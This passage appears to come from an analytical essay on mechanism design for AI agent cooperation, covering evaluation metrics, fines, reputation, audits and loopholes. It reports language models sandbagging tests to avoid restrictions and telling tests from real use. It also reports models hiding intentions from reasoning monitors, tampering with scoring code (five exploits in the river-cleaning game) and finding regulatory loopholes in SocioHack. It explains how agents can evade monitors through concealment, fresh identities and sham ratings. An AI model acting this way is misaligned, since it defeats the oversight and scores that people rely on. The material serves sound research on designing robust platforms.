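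Testing models against copies of themselves overstates how well cooperative models do with other partners. Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models and found that Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome with other models in 67% of games, compared with 88% with a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the drop was 44 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with other models than with a copy of itself, and was the worst partner for 14 of the 15 models.

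Across all models, the better a model scored with its own copy, the more its score fell with others. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because the prompts did not identify the partner and each model therefore gave the same answers with every partner. A model that always cooperates reaches mutual cooperation only as often as its partner cooperates, while one that always defects has no mutual cooperation to lose. The score also counts a lone defection and mutual defection as the same failure, so it shows that cooperative models did worse with mixed partners but does not measure how much payoff they lost to defectors.

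Averages over a test population are easy to shift, because adding several versions of one model gives that model's behaviour more weight. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, Marris and colleagues could make any of the three strategies rank first by plain average by changing how common each one was in the population.

An alternative, the deviation rating, treats the choice of a model as a move in a larger game between owners. It finds a joint lottery over the owners' choices that gives no owner a reason to commit to a fixed model instead. Many such lotteries may exist, so the method picks the one that makes switching as unattractive as possible. A model's rating is the change in an owner's expected payoff from switching to it. The highest possible rating is 0 because no owner can expect to gain by switching.

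In the cap game, the lottery settles on two defectors. A defector is rated 0 and a cooperator −1, because an owner who switched to a cooperator would lose 1. With the side payment of 1.5, the lottery settles on two cooperators. A cooperator is then rated 0 and a defector −0.5. The ratings show which agent an owner has reason to choose under given rules, so they are useful for checking whether a mechanism rewards cooperative models. Adding copies of a model does not change any of the ratings.

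However, the ratings do not measure exploitation. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the least on average but tied with GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning for the best average rank by deviation rating. A model can be a good choice against the partners in the lottery and still lose heavily to partners outside it.

### Cartels and missing victims

A cooperation rate counts any agreement between agents as a success, including a cartel. In the traveller's dilemma in *CoopEval*, for example, two sellers cooperate fully when both name the highest price, 5. A mechanism that keeps prices at the maximum therefore gets a perfect cooperation rate. It also gets a perfect score on average payoff, because the buyers are not players and their losses are not counted. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation may harm others in this way.

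All the welfare measures that Cobben and colleagues define likewise use only the two players' payoffs. In one of their scenarios, two psychiatrists running drug trials each decide whether to pressure patients into signing consent forms. Both psychiatrists do better if neither applies pressure than if both do, so the score happens to favour the patients. If pressuring patients had benefited both psychiatrists, the score would have favoured it regardless of the effect on patients.

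A sound measurement therefore needs each agent's payoff in each pairing, with transfers listed separately, and an estimate of what each agent would have earned otherwise. To detect exploitation, evaluators compare an agent's payoff with what it would earn under mutual cooperation, which requires test runs against a partner known to cooperate. To tell whether joining a mechanism harmed an agent, they compare its payoff with what it would earn with the same partners and no mechanism. Claude's 0.846 is below both the 1.5 from full cooperation and the 1.037 it averaged in the public goods game without contracts.

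The third requirement is to account for effects on people outside the game. When the two sellers raise their prices from 2 to 5, their combined payoff rises from 4 to 10. If one buyer pays each price, the buyers pay 6 more in total, which cancels the sellers' gain.

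## When agents can game the measurement

Fines, ratings and contracts depend on a record of what the agents did. An agent can earn a good record by cooperating, or it can defect and keep the defection out of the record. Its choice depends on how many resources hiding takes and how well it works.

### When hiding pays

Suppose a platform catches an open defector with probability *p* and charges it a fine *F*. Open defection pays only if the defection gain *g* exceeds *pF*. Now suppose the agent can spend *c* to lower its chance of getting caught from *p* to *r*. Defecting and hiding then pays if

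*g* > *rF* + *c*.

In a simple example, an agent gains 1 by defecting and pays a fine of 5 if caught. The monitor catches half of open defectors, but an agent can spend 0.3 on hiding its defection, which lowers the chance of being caught to one in ten. Open defection loses 1.5 on average (1 − 2.5), while hidden defection earns 0.2 (1 − 0.5 − 0.3). Agents therefore still gain by defecting, even though the fine is two and a half times what the platform would need if nobody hid.

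Raising the fine to 8 deters an agent that has only the original method of hiding, because hidden defection then loses 0.1. But a larger fine also makes it worth spending more to avoid detection. Suppose a more thorough method costs 0.8 and lowers the risk of being caught to one in a hundred. At a fine of 5, it earns 0.15, slightly less than the original method. At a fine of 8, it still earns 0.12, so the agent switches to it and keeps defecting. The fine would have to exceed 20 to make the thorough method unprofitable.

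According to *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, Becker held that a regulator can save money by detecting fewer offences and setting fines as high as possible. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not always best once offenders can spend money to avoid detection. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, adds that society gets nothing for this spending. Punishing concealment as a separate offence has the same flaw, since it gives offenders a reason to hide that offence too.

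Wrongful fines make the problem worse. If the platform wrongly fines a cooperator with probability *q*, hidden defection pays when *g* > (*r* − *q*)*F* + *c*. If the platform wrongly fines one cooperator in ten, and hiding lowers a defector's risk of a fine to the same one in ten, hidden defection pays whenever *g* > *c*, however large the fine.

Without wrongful fines, small improvements in monitoring can replace a large increase in the fine. At a fine of 5, the platform can deter the agent in the first example by raising *r* from 0.1 to just above 0.14, or *c* from 0.3 to just above 0.5. How the platform can raise either value depends on how agents hide.

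### New identities and false ratings

The easiest way for an agent to escape a bad record is often to start again under a new identifier. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) analyse a large population whose members play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the cap game. In every round some players leave and newcomers replace them, and everyone can look up the full history of any identifier.

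If players must keep their identifiers, full cooperation is an equilibrium as long as no more than half of them leave per round. Players sustain it by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This punishment stops working if new identifiers are free. In theory, a population-wide grim trigger could still sustain cooperation, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end it for everyone.

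A more robust arrangement requires newcomers to cooperate while established players defect against them. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than this one.

The dues lower the average payoff even if nobody cheats. Suppose a tenth of the agents in the cap game are replaced by newcomers each round, the dues last one round, and two newcomers who meet cooperate. An agent that defects and registers again gains 1 and then loses about 1.7 on average in the next round, so the dues deter it. But 18% of meetings pair a newcomer with an established agent, and the two earn a total of 3 instead of 4, so the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.91.

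An entry fee can replace the dues. In this example, a fee of 1.2 per identifier is enough, and established agents can then trust newcomers. But the fee excludes honest agents that expect to earn little, so Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person one free identifier per platform, which they can't replace. Encryption would keep it separate from the person's real name. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, because one owner can run many copies of an agent. Someone would also have to check that two owners are not the same person.

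Ratings can also be inaccurate because users withhold complaints. Friedman and Resnick set this problem aside by assuming an accurate public history, but they mention that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return. A missing complaint lowers a defector's risk without the defector giving anything up.

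Accomplices can also raise an agent's score with false praise. In Ng and Shen's simulated marketplace, each trade counted for a tenth of an agent's published score. Under that formula, an agent that made three sham trades with an accomplice for every stranger it cheated could keep its score above 0.7 out of 1 indefinitely. A charge on every trade would make this more expensive, but honest traders would pay it too.

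### Behaving well only during tests

An agent can also defect only when it doesn't detect an inspection, without altering the record. Suppose an agent gains 1 each time it defects, and a platform inspects half of all deals, catches every defection in the deals it inspects, and charges a fine of 5. An agent that always defects loses 1.5 per deal on average. An agent that recognises four out of five inspections can cooperate in those deals and defect in the rest. It gains 1 in 60% of deals and pays the fine in 10%, which leaves it 0.1 per deal better off on average than an honest agent.

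Language models can game measurements to some extent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues in which frontier models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. It also cites experiments in which models deliberately did worse on a test after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

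Selection can produce the same pattern in a model that doesn't understand its situation. If developers retrain or withdraw models whenever they detect misconduct, misconduct that escapes detection survives. Bergemann and colleagues also point to evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

### Hiding ability

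Some rules depend on what an agent can do. A platform might excuse an agent that could not deliver, or give an agent more freedom after it passes a test. Self-reports and test scores then become part of the measurement, and an agent can fail on purpose.

Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the asymmetry that a capable agent can pretend to be less capable by underperforming, but a weak agent can't pass a test that is beyond it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies this asymmetry to agents whose private information changes over time.

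In the main example, an agent sees which action suits the situation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then acts. The designer wants that action, but the agent prefers a higher one, and the difference is the agent's bias. An agent's ability is the highest action it can take. The designer tests the agent and then sets an upper limit on its actions, such as a spending limit. If the designer knew the bias, the best limit would be 1 minus the bias, or the agent's ability if that is lower.

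Suppose first that the more capable agents are less biased. A weak agent has an ability of 0.7 and a bias of 0.4, so its best limit is 0.6. A strong agent has an ability of 1 and a bias of 0.1, so its best limit is 0.9. The weak agent would like the higher limit but can't pass the test for it, and the strong agent has no reason to fail it on purpose. The designer does as well as if it knew both agents' abilities and biases.

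Now suppose the strong agent is more biased, with a bias of 0.4, while a weak agent has an ability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.1. The best limits are 0.6 for the strong agent and 0.8 for the weak one. The strong agent would deliberately fail the test to get the higher limit, so the test is useless and the designer's best option is to give both the same limit. If the two kinds are equally common, the best shared limit is about 0.71.

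A platform that imposes stricter rules on agents with high scores gives capable agents a reason to score badly. Passing a test can prove that an agent is able to solve a hard problem, but not that it is cooperative, because a defector can also cooperate during a test.

### Scoring agents against each other

When nobody can check a report directly, a designer can compare it with other agents' reports. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a situation that is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, both agents see a high signal. If it is bad, one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal. The designer wants both to act only when the situation is good, but each agent always prefers to act, so an agent that saw a low signal has an incentive to report a high one.

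The designer rewards each agent according to both reports, using a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest report.

| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports low** | 1 | −1 |

An agent that saw a high signal believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other agent did too. If the other agent reports honestly, reporting high scores 5/9 on average and reporting low scores 1/3. An agent that saw a low signal knows the other saw a high one, so it scores 1 by reporting low and 7/9 by reporting high. Honesty scores 2/9 more on average in both cases. If a lie could gain an agent 1 outside the scoring, the designer can multiply the scores by more than 4.5 so that the agent still gains more by being honest.

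Bergemann and colleagues prove that a version of this method can get agents to carry out any plan within their abilities. The result requires agents with different private information to hold different beliefs about each other, and the designer to know these beliefs. Rewards must also be free and unlimited, which is plausible for a reward signal in training but not for money on a trading platform.

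The theorem shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, and the paper leaves collusion to future work. In the example, two agents that always report high get 7/9 each, while honest agents average 2/3. Each could then gain by switching to a low report, so their collusion is itself a social dilemma. Repeated play or a side contract could sustain the collusion, as they do in cartels.

There is some evidence that peer scoring works on language models. Bergemann and colleagues report that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used it to rank answers for further training and recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

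### Tampering with the score

An agent that can access the scoring software may be able to change the result directly. Gallego examined this in the river-cleaning game, where showing Gemini 3.1 Pro the four social metrics had raised the efficiency of its programs by 54%. The prompts presented the metrics as information and told the model to maximise reward. Gallego found no sign of cheating in these runs.

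In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. One agent used each exploit while the other nine ran ordinary programs. The table shows the cheating agent's reward when the others ran a simple program that never cleaned and when they ran an optimised one.

| | Simple partners | Optimised partners |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit | 17 | 104 |
| Exploit 1 | 34 | 1,000 |
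| Exploit 2 | 103 | 103 |
| Exploit 3 | 765 | 765 |
| Exploit 4 | 999 | 999 |
| Exploits combined | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The largest increase was 59-fold with simple partners, partly because an honest agent earned so little with them, and 9.6-fold with optimised partners. The second exploit gained nothing against optimised partners because it also removed the benefit of their cleaning.

Some of the exploits also improved the social metrics, but only ones that benefited the other agents as well. With the fourth exploit, efficiency reached 5.99, more than twice the best honest programs' average of 2.75, and sustainability was also higher. A designer who chose programs by these metrics would have picked this exploit over every honest program. All five exploits also passed the automatic code check and a short trial run.

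The experiment shows what a model can do when someone asks it to cheat, but it is still unknown whether a model would do the same while simply trying to raise its reward.

### Loopholes in written rules

An agent does not have to hide or tamper if a loophole in the rules permits what it wants to do. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how readily models find such loopholes. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations without the amendments that closed known loopholes, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 move the planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

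The researchers trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning to write strategies that scored well under each set of rules. The prompts contained the rules and the scoring criteria but did not ask for loopholes. A second model simulated what each strategy would achieve. After each successful exploit, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

On the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that lawmakers, regulators or companies later closed, while four other models found between 46% and 52%. About 91% of the trained model's strategies matched one of these loopholes.

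The model had much of this ability before training. When the researchers sampled many strategies from the untrained model, it found 54% of the real loopholes. In the fictional worlds, it did better than the trained model, 61% to 52%. The model may have read about the real loopholes, which were public, but memory of particular cases can't easily explain its success in the fictional worlds.

Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole but barely changed how many it found. The concealment condition suggests this is because a strategy that stays within the letter of the rules carries no risk of a fine, so *r* is zero and the size of the fine doesn't matter. The agent weighs its gain only against the effort of finding the loophole.

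The models' own safeguards were also weak. Models often refused when the researchers asked for loopholes directly, but almost never when asked to achieve a high score. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. On three high-stakes regulations, the most effective change to training lowered the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five regulations. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes even as earlier ones were closed one at a time. Many of the added rules banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later strategies complied with the new wording and worked in the same way.

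One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, both simulated the outcomes and judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole. Its judgements on matches agreed with those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not an estimate of real damage. They also suggest using such models to test proposed rules before they take effect, with experts checking each supposed loophole. A platform could test its own rules this way.

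### When a measure is safe to optimise

Loopholes exist because a rule rewards something slightly different from what its designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines when such a difference is harmless. It calls a measure unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises the measure can lower performance on the true goal.

In the basic cap game, the number of caps that change hands meets this standard as a measure of social welfare, because the two always rise together.

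The standard fails once agents can mend their caps, because the count doesn't reflect whether a cap was mended. Suppose both agents hand over mended caps 90% of the time and keep their caps otherwise. They hand over 1.8 caps on average, and total welfare is 4.7. If they switch to always handing over unmended caps, the count rises to 2 and welfare falls to 4, so a platform that rewarded the count would give more reward for the worse behaviour.

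Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable when agents can choose any mixture of actions. A measure is then unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true goal does, or if either the measure or the goal scores all behaviour the same. Leaving out a seemingly minor detail usually makes a measure hackable.

Restricting the agents' options can make an imperfect measure safe. Suppose both agents must always keep their caps (welfare 2, count 0), always hand over unmended caps (welfare 4, count 2) or always hand over mended ones (welfare 5, count 2). Switching to an option with a higher count then never lowers welfare, although the count still gives agents no reason to mend. A platform could similarly limit agents to a short list of approved contracts, but the agents would lose any better deal not on the list.

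### Random audits

An audit works against concealment if it examines something the agent's method of hiding doesn't alter. Suppose an audit always exposes a hidden defection in the first example, where the fine is 5 and the hiding cost is 0.3. The platform then has to audit just under 5% of deals to make hiding unprofitable. If ordinary monitoring also wrongly fines one cooperator in ten, and audits don't correct these mistakes, the platform has to audit about 16%.

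Each audit costs money and reduces the privacy of honest owners, whose agents may hold confidential information. Audits must also be hard to predict, because an agent that recognises most of them can behave well just for those deals. The platform would therefore have to inspect real deals without warning or build tests that closely resemble them.

Sanchirico recommends designing investigations to exploit liars' weaknesses. People find it difficult to keep a false story consistent, and accomplices may betray each other. A platform could likewise question two agents separately and compare their accounts. Checking for inconsistencies may be less useful against language models, which can generate a detailed story and share it with an accomplice in advance. Encouraging betrayal could remain useful if the agents have different owners and the platform rewards whichever reports the other first.

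The monitor may also have interests of its own. Bergemann and colleagues model a biased monitor that knows how biased a stronger agent is. Giving the monitor more power lets it correct the agent more precisely, but also steers the agent towards the monitor's own preference. In one example, the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the agent's is either 0 or 0.3. If the agent is biased less than about 9% of the time, the designer should let the monitor only approve or reject the agent. If the agent is biased more than about 12% of the time, the designer should let the monitor set the agent's rewards.

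### Protected records and secret measures

Protecting the record means that agents can read it but not change it. Gallego lists standard ways to do this, including read-only access, checks for unauthorised changes, and running the agents' programs separately from the game. But programs may need extensive access to plan routes and divide up work, and the same access makes cheating possible. A protected record also doesn't stop sham trades, because the trades really took place.

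A platform can instead keep its measure secret, so that agents don't know what to hide. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows that a designer can commit to a set of rules and run them without revealing their details. The commitment prevents the designer from changing the rules afterwards, which agents subject to secret rules would otherwise worry about.

Honest agents can't deliberately comply with a secret rule. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, since a fine influences only agents that expect it. And agents can learn a secret measure from its results. In SocioHack, the model never saw the list of actions that the simulator recognised or how those actions changed the outcome, but it used its scores to find the loopholes.

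A platform can avoid much of this problem by publishing the rule and keeping secret only which deals it will audit. An honest agent then knows how to comply, and a defector can't tell which deals are safe to cheat on.
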